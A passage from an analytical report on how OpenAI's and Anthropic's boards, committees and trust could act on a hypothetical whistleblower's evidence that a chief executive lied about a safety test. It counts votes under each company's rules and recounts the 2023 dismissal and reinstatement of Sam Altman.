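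According to the same summary, David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, calculated that Altman would need only two other directors on his side to keep his job. That doesn't fit the rule, because if two of the six other directors opposed dismissal, the remaining four would be exactly two thirds. Two allies would be enough only if Altman's own vote counted, since dismissal would then take five of seven votes. Either Schizer was counting all seven directors or the summary has simplified the rule, and the text of the bylaws would show which.

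Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers engaged Schizer as an expert witness, so he had a reason to present the change unfavorably. That matters less for a voting threshold than for an opinion, because anyone with the bylaws can check the threshold.

Shopifreaks added that only about a third of the largest listed US companies still use supermajority rules, which most governance organizations regard as a way to entrench managers. That figure probably covers mainly shareholder votes, so it's only loosely comparable to a board vote. The rule is defensible, since dismissing a chief executive can do great damage and a supermajority is less likely than a bare majority to act on a misunderstanding. The engineer's evidence might well persuade the required four of six directors. But the rule also makes it harder to dismiss a chief executive who has lied to the board.

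### The engineer's report, vote by vote

Imagine that the fictional chief executive holds Altman's seats on both boards. The Committee's members would need to get through up to four votes:

1. The Committee finds that he misled the board. If it still has five members, three votes would normally be enough. If only Kolter and Christiano serve, both must agree. He has no vote.
2. The Foundation board accepts the finding and decides that he should go. Five of its nine directors must agree. He has a vote unless he steps aside, and so do any allies.
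3. The Foundation board replaces one or more Group directors. This again takes five of nine, with the same people voting. It is necessary only if too few Group directors would vote to dismiss him.
4. The Group board dismisses him, which takes four of its six non-employee directors. He has no vote, but his allies do.

The figures for the Foundation board assume that a simple majority decides. Under the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, a majority could add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. Whether the Foundation's current bylaws have the same rule is unverified.

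It wouldn't make much difference if the chief executive stepped aside from the Foundation's votes. Eight directors would remain, and a majority would still be five. A wavering director might find it easier to vote against him if he weren't in the room to argue his case.

The outcome depends on the six directors who sit on both boards and don't work for OpenAI. If four of them want the executive out, they can dismiss him directly at a Group board meeting. If only three do, that vote fails, but together with Kolter and Christiano they have five votes on the Foundation board, enough to change the Group board's membership. They could replace one of his supporters, which could make the next vote four to two. They could also remove two supporters and leave the seats empty temporarily, because three votes out of four is more than two thirds. If only two of the six want him out, they, Kolter and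 Christiano are one vote short on the Foundation board, and he stays.

The chief executive therefore needs three allies to survive a vote of the Group board and four to survive a Foundation board that is prepared to replace people. In this case, the Foundation's control means only that he needs one more ally. It made even less difference before Christiano joined, when Kolter was the only Foundation director not on the Group board. The chief executive's accusers then needed four of the six either way, unless he stepped aside.

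The Committee may have more power than it appears to, depending on who belongs to it, which the Foundation hasn't recently confirmed. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve on it, its five members are also a majority of the Foundation board. A unanimous Committee could then replace a Group director and, with that director's support, dismiss the chief executive without persuading anyone else. If the Committee has only two members, they would need three more votes on the Foundation board.

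Those votes would be hard to get in practice. Members of the Foundation board would have to remove colleagues who sit with them on both boards for disagreeing with them about the chief executive. They would also have to find a replacement quickly. Kolter can't take the seat while he chairs the Committee, and if Christiano took it, another director would have to leave the Group board to keep the promise to California.

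Taylor's position is awkward too. He chairs both boards, so he would normally preside at every meeting that follows the Committee's. According to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his*, he has said publicly that he sees every day why Altman is "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. Some shareholders have privately suggested Taylor as Altman's successor. Other directors could suspect him of protecting the chief executive or of wanting the job.

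Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that the nonprofit board could still dismiss OpenAI's leaders in theory, but that Altman had made this "extremely unlikely" because the board was now much more tightly under his control. That was in May 2025, before the reorganization and before Christiano joined. Axios' point about the directors still has some force, because most of them were already on the board by then. But dismissal would no longer require most of the people who work closely with Altman to rebel, since three of the six would be enough.

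It is also unclear which interests the Group directors may consider at the last vote. They must consider only the mission if dismissing a chief executive for lying about a safety test is a safety issue, but they can also weigh the effect on the company's value if it is a personnel matter. The mission-only rule covers the Committee's decisions, so a finding from the Committee would make it easier to defend treating the dismissal as a safety issue. This is a good reason for the engineer to write to the Committee as well as to Compliance.

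Foundation directors also have reason to worry about the charity's finances. The Foundation's stake in the Group was worth about $130 billion when the reorganization closed. It also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays off only if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could make the Foundation favor speed when deciding on releases. The warrant could also make directors reluctant to lose a successful chief executive.

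Dismissal wouldn't take away his seats as a director. The Foundation board could remove him from the Group board by the same majority of five. If he kept his seat on the Foundation board, he could still vote on the Group's future directors, including those who might consider rehiring him.

### Is the power to stop a release enough?

The Committee might not need to dismiss anyone. A frontier company relies on new models to make money and stay ahead of its rivals, so its chief executive has a strong reason to avoid a delay. If the Committee can act alone, it can withhold approval for the next model until he hands over his messages, without any other director having to take a side.

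There is a sound safety reason for doing so, because if he lied about one test result, the Committee can't rely on the next one that reaches it through him. It could demand that testers report to it directly and that he take no part in release decisions until an investigation is over. Both demands could plausibly count as "mitigation measures", though nobody has tested how broadly that phrase applies. They would deal with much of the danger and let the company keep its chief executive while the directors investigated.

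But this works only when the Committee has a release to stop, and much of what a chief executive might do wrong has no connection to one. Altman's outside investments are an example. Mint reported that he had asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion startup in which he is one of the largest investors, and had sought its backing for Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he holds shares. Such requests aren't necessarily improper, since a chief executive can disclose his interest and leave the decision to others. But if an employee had evidence that a chief executive had hidden such a stake from the board, the Committee would have no model to delay and probably no authority over the subject. The complaint would belong with the Group's audit and risk committee, and the directors who voted on it could consider the company's profits as well as its mission.

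The Committee's powers are also poorly suited to dealing with retaliation. If the chief executive fired the engineer for complaining, the Committee could argue that punishing safety staff damages the safety process, which it oversees. Halting an unrelated model until she got her job back would be much harder to justify. The Committee's powers are better suited to secret use of an unreleased model, because it oversees development as well as deployment. But halting a release would not stop the chief executive from using the model inside the company, so the Committee would have to rely on its approval right.

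The mission-only rule also limits how the Committee can bargain. Its members may not hold back a safe model merely to punish someone. They need a reason connected to safety, and they no longer have one once the chief executive has met their conditions. He would then still be in office and would know who had reported him. Much of the harm from a delay would also fall on employees and customers, some of whom would blame the Committee.

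The committee can therefore use its release power to help get records from a reluctant chief executive and remove him from the safety process. The power doesn't let it decide whether he should keep his job, and is little help to an employee whose complaint is about money or retaliation.

### What a public offering would change

*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its registration document in June 2026 but had not decided on timing. By late September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*, Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident safety claims about its models, because investors' expectations might otherwise push it to put safety second. Meanwhile, the company was seeking at least $30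 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic began trading on 19 November (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), and much of what outsiders know about who votes on what there comes from its prospectus. If OpenAI filed to go public, it would have to publish its registration document, with its bylaws attached, at least 15 days before it started pitching shares to investors. Outsiders could then easily look up how many votes it takes to dismiss Altman.

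Selling new shares, whether privately or on an exchange, would shrink the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation would still appoint every Group director, since that right comes from the Class N stock, but the other shareholders could a little more easily reach the two thirds needed to remove one. After a listing, directors who dismissed a chief executive could also see the share price fall within minutes. A May commentary in Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, argues that OpenAI has moved steadily closer to being an ordinary for-profit company since 2023. A listing would continue that shift, although the agreements with the attorneys general would still apply.

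Altman's condition for going public also gives the Committee some leverage of its own. Members who believed that a chief executive had lied about a safety test could hardly support a confident claim about safety. If the company made such a claim in its prospectus anyway, investors who lost money could sue.

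## Anthropic: how far the Trust's power over directors reaches

Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. Shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The spokesperson added that this would remain true after the Trust had appointed a majority of the directors. The prospectus doesn't appear to have changed this. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded that the prospectus gives the Trust power only through the membership of the board.

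The trustees can, however, choose most of the directors, who do have the power to dismiss him. If the engineer's evidence convinces the trustees, they can take it to the directors they elected and replace any who refuse to act on it.

### The Class T share

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have a reason to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose when a decision could have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not change the Trust's rights, because no one else holds Class T stock.

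The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the Trust would start with one of the board's five seats, then get a second and a third as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic has since enlarged the board to seven seats, so a majority is now four.

The Trust was slow to use the right after acquiring it. According to press reports in 2024, the right was expected to cover three of five seats by that November. Only in April 2026 did Anthropic announce that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, which gave Trust-appointed directors a majority. That majority ended after just over five weeks, when Jay Kreps, a Trust appointee who runs the software company Confluent, left the board in May. As of 7 October, the trustees had not filled his seat, although the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) gave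 them the right to do so.

The Trust should be able to replace a director quickly. It is the only holder of Class T stock, so the trustees don't need any other shareholder's support, and the chief executive has no vote. The trustees do need to agree with each other, but it is unverified whether a simple majority is enough. Christopher Stubbs's arrival in October took the Trust from three members to four, so a vote could split evenly.

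The directors whom the trustees elect owe duties to the company and have to use their own judgment, as every director does. The trustees may choose someone who is likely to take a failed safety test seriously, but a director who promised, before seeing the evidence, to dismiss the chief executive would be breaching her duties. Still, TheWrap pointed out that directors wouldn't easily forget who had nominated them and why. The trustees can also remove these directors, which gives them a good reason to hear the trustees out.

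### The seven seats before and after the listing

loops worked out from the October 2026 charter who filled each seat. The prospectus leaves the Trust with a majority but changes who elects the other three directors.

| Seats | Directors in October 2026 | Elected before the offering by | Elected after the offering by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Holders of common shares | Shareholders generally, with Founder LLC casting 50.1% of the votes |
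| One | Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred shares | The same |
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust, though one seat may need a committee's consent |

Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, an investment firm. Investors in private companies usually buy preferred shares, which normally convert into common shares when the company lists. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the prospectus has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. If the preferred shares no longer exist, the investors have lost their own seat, and whoever holds it will depend on the founders for re-election.

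Press accounts disagree about how many directors the Trust can elect on its own. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Class T share carries the right to elect four of the seven directors. Other coverage says the Trust elects three outright, while the seventh director needs the consent of the board's nominating committee.

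The cover of the registration statement supports the figure of four directors, because it says the Class T directors "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of the board, and three of seven would not be a majority. But it also says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors, which leaves room for an exception. Most likely, the Trust elects four directors and needs consent for one of them, which would make the two accounts compatible, though the cover doesn't confirm the consent rule.

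Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, but it is less certain which charter applied then. Anthropic planned to issue the founders' Class F share immediately before the offering was complete, and to authorize a new class of employee shares on completion. An offering is complete when the banks pay for the shares, usually a day or two after trading starts. The new charter takes effect only when Anthropic files it with Delaware, so the October version may still have applied on the first morning.

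The Tech Portal described the founders' share as already in place, which fits this sequence but doesn't prove that Anthropic had filed the new charter. The new charter should be in force by now, or very close to it. Charters are public, so the filed text would settle the question about the nominating committee.

### Counting the votes on a dismissal

In this hypothetical, the fictional chief executive holds Dario Amodei's seat, and his sister is president and chair of the board. The directors the Trust elected have read the review file, believe he lied, and want to remove him. The other directors want him to stay.

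Under Delaware law's default rules, a board can act at a meeting only if the directors present fill a majority of its seats, with empty seats counted in the total. A board with seven seats therefore needs four directors present. A motion passes only if a majority of the directors present vote for it, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. A company can change these rules in its charter or bylaws, as OpenAI did for dismissals.

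| Trust's fourth seat | Who takes part | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant | All six directors | 4 of 6 | 3–3, he stays |
| Vacant | All except the chief executive | 3 of 5 | 3–2, dismissed |
| Vacant | All except him and his sister | 3 of 4 | 3–1, dismissed |
| Filled | All seven directors | 4 of 7 | 4–3, dismissed |
| Filled | All except the chief executive | 4 of 6 | 4–2, dismissed |
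| Filled | All except him and his sister | 3 of 5 | 4–1, dismissed |

He keeps his job only in the first row, which describes the board in October if he insisted on voting. The Trust's three directors could not dismiss him then unless he left the room or another director joined them. If someone who agreed with them filled the fourth seat, they could dismiss him whatever he did.

The empty seat could also prevent the board from meeting. If the three directors on his side stayed away, the Trust's three would be one short of the four needed for a quorum, and any vote they took would be invalid. With the seat filled, the four directors elected by the Trust could meet and decide without anyone else. If one of the Trust's three current directors also resigned, its side would lose 2–3 with him voting and tie 2–2 without him.

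The October charter let the chief executive break a tied vote only if he had no conflict of interest, and he would clearly have one in a vote on his own dismissal. Barring him from breaking the tie would do little to help his accusers, though, because a tied motion fails and he would keep his job.

The tie-break matters more for the votes that come first. Suppose he proposes to close the investigation, or to give it to the company's usual law firm, and the board splits 3–3. The tie-break would let him win. Otherwise, the motion would fail and the investigation would continue. He might argue that choosing a law firm is ordinary business and that he has no conflict. loops doesn't explain who would decide whether he is right, and it is unclear whether the tie-break survives in the new charter.

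#### When the accusation covers both Amodeis

Suppose the engineer also has a message showing that the president knew about the failed test and helped prepare the slide. Both executives would then have a conflict and should leave the room. Hastings, as lead independent director, would be the natural person to chair the meeting.

With the fourth seat vacant, four directors would remain, exactly enough for a valid meeting. The Trust's three directors could outvote Razavi, but she could prevent the vote by not attending. With the seat filled, five directors would remain and three votes would be enough, so the Trust's side could win even if one of its four directors disagreed.

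If each of them steps aside only when accused, a vote to dismiss both is therefore slightly easier to pass than a vote to dismiss him alone. But his sister ought to step aside in either case, because few people could fairly judge whether to dismiss their own brother. Dismissing both is a harder decision because the company would lose its two most senior executives at once, with no obvious successor. Some directors might prefer to dismiss one and restrict the other, and the evidence may not be equally strong against both.

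Razavi's vote could also settle the matter the other way. If she believed the engineer, there would be four votes to dismiss the executive, even with the seat vacant and both siblings voting. An investor's representative might worry that losing him would hurt the share price, but investors have little reason to keep an executive who lies to a board on which they are represented.

#### When a director isn't convinced

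If the board is full and everyone votes, the Trust's side needs the votes of all four of its directors to win. If one of them thinks the chief executive made an honest mistake, the motion fails 3–4. The trustees could then remove that director and elect somebody else, and the new board could vote again.

The trustees are in a stronger position than OpenAI's Committee. To replace a Group director, the Committee's members would need five of the nine votes on the Foundation board, where the accused and his allies also vote. But removing a director would be a drastic step. The doubtful director has read the file, and the trustees may not have. If they remove her because they dislike her conclusion, others may reasonably wonder whether the next director will feel free to judge independently.

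If the consent rule requires the nominating committee to approve one of the Trust's four choices, the trustees may be unable to fill that seat quickly. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. She isn't known to have a veto, and she should take no part in a decision that affects a case against her brother, but the committee can still protect him by delaying. The Trust would then have three directors it elects freely and one vacant seat, which would put it back in the first half of the table, where the result depends on whether the chief executive agrees to leave the room.

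#### What happens to his seat on the board

Dismissing Dario Amodei as chief executive wouldn't remove him from the board, and the Trust can't remove him as a director because he isn't a Class T director. After the offering, that decision belongs mostly to Founder LLC, whose vote any four of its seven members can direct, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Four of the five founders other than the Amodeis could therefore remove both siblings from the board, but they couldn't dismiss either from their jobs without the board.

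Financial Express describes Founder LLC as giving a vote to each "continuing" founder. If that means a founder who still works at Anthropic, dismissal would also remove the chief executive's vote. The remaining six members could split 3–3. In a dispute, the definition of "continuing" could decide whether he has a say in his own return.

### How shareholders can overrule the Trust

The trustees also have to consider what might happen after they act. In the 2023 design, there were three ways to make a change that materially altered the Trust or its rights:

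- The trustees and the shareholders both agree to it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors both agree to it. This was possible only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders votes for it, whatever the trustees think.

Only the supermajority vote threatens trustees who are pursuing a complaint, because nobody can use the other two against their will. Morley and colleagues did not say how large that majority must be.

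An earlier version of the charter suggests how high the voting threshold might be. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quoted a clause that could be satisfied in two ways. The first was a vote of at least 85% of ordinary voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares. The second was a combination of a portion of the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A preferred shares, and at least 75% of the voting power of the other voting preferred shares.

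This clause may not be the override. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* called Anthropic's description odd and misleading if it referred to this clause, and suggested that the company might have meant the unpublished trust agreement instead. loops came to a similar view of the October charter, which has a clause for converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock but requires the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops found nothing else in the charter that would let shareholders overrule the Trust, so the means of doing so is presumably in the trust agreement.

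An override might still be possible if shareholders can amend the trust agreement without the trustees. They might then be able to replace the trustees or limit their powers, and new trustees could give the consent that the charter requires. Whether the agreement allows such amendments is unverified.

#### Founder LLC and the employees' shares

The listing makes at least part of the old voting arithmetic obsolete. The route that depended on preferred shares can't work in the same form if those shares have converted, and the founders have gained a great deal of voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' special class of shares.

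If the 85% threshold still applied and the founders' share counted toward it, Founder LLC would contribute 50.1 percentage points and need 34.9 more. Those would have to come from the 49.9 points held by Class A shareholders, so about 70% of Class A votes would have to support the founders. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares themselves, according to figures that Financial Express took from the amended prospectus, but they would still need many other shareholders.

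The threshold may be quite different under the new arrangements, however, and the employees' new Class E shares suggest that it is. These shares carry a vote only on "certain limited matters", a phrase that Financial Express and NDTV Profit both repeated without listing the matters. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support would make sense if those matters include changes to the Trust.

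If he is right, staff would also vote on whether to overrule the trustees. The engineer would have a Class E share, and so would the colleagues who ran the test with her. They would know more about the accusation than an outside investor could. But most employees own shares or options in Anthropic, and many joined because they trusted its leaders. They might also hear the chief executive's side long before they heard the evidence.

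An override could not come quickly enough to prevent a dismissal. A board can meet at short notice, while a listed company usually needs weeks to give formal notice of a shareholder vote and send out documents explaining the proposal. But the founders and employees could use an override to reverse the dismissal afterwards, by stripping the Trust of its seats, electing new directors, and having the new board rehire the chief executive. They would have to do so in public, and Anthropic would have to explain to investors why it had removed the trustees who had caught its chief executive lying. This public scrutiny is the trustees' best protection, as long as they are willing to disclose their reasons.

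#### The voting agreement

An older agreement might restrict the Trust's choice of directors even if no one overrules it. The October charter refers to a Voting Agreement, and its wording implies that the Trust is a party to it. Shareholders in private companies commonly use such agreements to promise to elect each other's chosen directors. If the Trust made such a promise, it might have had to use one of its seats for someone the founders or investors preferred. The agreement is unpublished, so whether it restricts the Trust's choices is unverified.

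Voting agreements between a private company's shareholders usually end when the company lists. If Anthropic's ended too, the trustees may be freer now than they were in October. But the founders, the Trust and the company may have signed a new agreement for the listing, or written a similar restriction into the new charter. The reported consent rule for one seat would be such a restriction.

#### After the founders

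The founders' special votes are temporary. According to The Standard, once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F stock no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust will run Anthropic from then on, because the founders will no longer be there to outvote it.

The change could also make it harder for the trustees to replace a director who wouldn't act on a complaint. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove a director from a board divided this way only for cause, which generally means serious misconduct. Voting to keep a chief executive whom the trustees distrust wouldn't count as cause. Anthropic can write a different rule into its charter, and would need to for the trustees to keep their present power to remove directors.

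Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust loses the Class T stock. Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. This protects the mission better than it protects an employee, who needs someone willing to enforce those provisions.

### Is the Trust powerless?

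In 2024 a critic argued on LessWrong that the Trust might be powerless even if shareholders never overruled the trustees. If the trustees knew that shareholders could take away their powers for doing something unpopular, they might never try it, and from the outside this would look the same as a Trust that was satisfied with how the company was run. He didn't claim that shareholders had ever overruled the trustees or were planning to.

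He also couldn't think of a good reason for Anthropic to withhold the size of the supermajority unless the figure would make the Trust look weak. His suspicion was reasonable, but the secrecy is weak evidence, since companies keep agreements private for many reasons, including habit and legal advice. He made a better, practical suggestion that if Anthropic didn't want to publish the agreement, it could show it to an outside auditor who would publish an opinion on it.

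Anthropic defended the override by arguing that an experimental structure would probably need correcting. Its lawyers added that shareholders needed some protection against the trustees' actions. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that "stability is a key" and that the company's founders didn't want it to fall apart.

A stronger argument, which the lawyers didn't make so directly, is that without an override nobody could correct five trustees who had gone badly wrong while controlling the board of a company worth over a trillion dollars. The trustees choose their own successors and own no part of the company. The critic objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that making the Trust as powerful as possible might not be right, and that some other group should perhaps be able to step in.

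Both sides have a point. The usual argument for an override is that it lets shareholders check the trustees. But that argument is much weaker for an accusation against the chief executive, if he, his sister and his co-founders are among those who would use the override.

#### What the filing settled

The voting rules in the prospectus mostly remove the critic's worry that a few big investors could overrule the trustees. Business partners' Class N shares generally have no vote, and ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders on general matters or the Trust on its own directors. Anthropic also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that lower the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A shareholder who sued directors for dismissing a successful chief executive over a safety test would therefore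 find it hard to argue that she hadn't been told of the risk.

The filing also confirmed that the Trust is meant to elect a majority of the directors permanently, instead of at the end of a timetable whose milestones outsiders could not see. It made clear that the founders can't use their 50.1% in an ordinary election to remove the directors the Trust chooses.

It moved the danger from the investors to the founders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run" Anthropic indefinitely. That fairly describes ordinary business, since they hold the top jobs and have the deciding vote on most shareholder matters. It is less accurate for a dismissal, where the directors in the Trust's four seats can outvote those in the founders' three unless the founders persuade enough employees to help them change the Trust.

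It is therefore too strong to call the Trust powerless. The trustees can put a new director on the board without the accused having a vote, that director can inspect the company's records, and four such directors can dismiss him. The Trust isn't known to have ever removed a director. In October 2026 it didn't have its full majority because a seat the trustees had the right to fill was empty, not because of a clause in an unpublished agreement.

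Anthropic could bar a founder and his close relatives from voting on an override while the board is investigating him. If the Amodeis were excluded, the other five would make Founder LLC's decision. Anthropic could also publish the threshold for an override and the matters on which employees may vote, so that trustees who received the engineer's letter could work out in advance whether they were likely to keep their seats.

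## The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive after two of his most senior colleagues brought them accusations against him. The directors didn't need anyone else's consent to dismiss him, but they were unable to keep him out. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

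Altman's dismissal is by far the best-documented case of senior staff taking accusations against an AI company's chief executive to directors who could dismiss him. Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission. According to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026), the evidence that the court unsealed in January 2026 included partial depositions, or sworn pretrial testimony, from most of the people involved. Musk owns a competitor, and his lawyers wanted damaging testimony about Altman. OpenAI's lawyers also questioned witnesses, and some of the answers weakened the staff's case against him.

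### What Sutskever and Murati told the directors

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder and a director. In an October 2025 deposition, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Three of the board's nine members left during 2023, leaving Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority now took four votes instead of five, and exactly four directors might vote against Altman. The vacant seats made his dismissal possible, whereas Anthropic's vacant seat in October 2026 would have made a dismissal harder.

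According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. After Sutskever talked with the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

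He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described roughly 70 pages of memos about both Altman and Brockman, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. This probably doesn't conflict with the 52-page figure, which counts only the memo about Altman, because Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman.

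Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots. According to International Business Times UK, she told the New Yorker that she had taken her observations to the directors and still stood by them. The New York Times, as cited by Fortune (2024), reported that the board relied partly on her criticism when it forced Altman out. In court she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he undermined her in her job. Sutskever's memo had a section about "subtle retaliation" against her for giving Altman feedback.

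The directors had complaints of their own. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, said it had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication over that release. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her account calls for caution, but it fits Toner's. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

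Neither Sutskever nor Murati followed a complaints procedure, and OpenAI did not announce its whistleblower hotline until the following March. Their accusations reached the right people because Sutskever was a director and knew which other directors to approach. The fictional engineer would not be a director or know which directors to approach.

### Two claims about safety approval

One accusation closely resembles the engineer's. In late 2022, according to the New Yorker, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved certain features of a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. She could check his statement because the panel's decisions were on file and, as a director, she had the right to see them. No court or regulator has ruled on the claim. Altman disputes or doesn't recall several events in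 the New Yorker's account, but it's unclear from International Business Times UK's summary whether this is one of them.

If the claim is true, Toner had evidence of a false statement to the board for almost a year before the dismissal. The board was larger and friendlier to Altman when she got it, so she would probably have lost a vote, and a director can do little with such evidence if her colleagues don't want to act on it.

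The other claim concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, with screenshots from Murati, but he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He also testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had been for or against that.

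Murati's testimony is firsthand, so it is much stronger than the memo. But it describes a false statement to a colleague, and directors who relied on it would have had to show why it mattered to them. David Schizer, the governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, offered a reason based on facts they asked him to assume: that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe.

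### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Murati would be interim chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities, but it gave no example. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors hadn't consulted the company's largest investors. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that day.

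Three more people then quit, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). In his message to staff on his return, Altman welcomed back Pachocki and Aleksander Madry. Both were members of the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it six months later. An employee who complained to the Committee about Altman that spring would have been writing to a group that included two people who had quit when the board dismissed him.

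Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, whatever happened to the company. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

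According to McCauley, the directors also heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati, now in charge of the company, wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and later testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). The board soon replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

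On Monday, Microsoft, the largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. Employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join them. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an automated summary of an article in The Verge, gives the number of signatures as more than 750. An automated summary is a weak source for an exact figure, but press reports at the time also said that nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had signed. Sutskever signed too, and testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

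On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. The terms were a compromise:

- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.
- Bret Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him and D'Angelo.
- Altman returned as chief executive, but without a seat on the board until March 2024.
- Taylor and Summers would oversee an outside review of what had happened.
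- Microsoft would have an observer on the board without a vote.

Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort and wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will".

### Altman's and OpenAI's account

Altman denies the central accusation. Under oath in May 2026, he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". His lawyers complained in a brief that Musk's lawyer had used the cross-examination to present "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

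OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about those allegations, mostly asking how he knew what he had written. His claim that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever hadn't asked Lightcap about it. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether anyone had. One of his examples of lying was that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That is a fault, but it is hard to prove as a lie because a manager may do it to avoid an argument.

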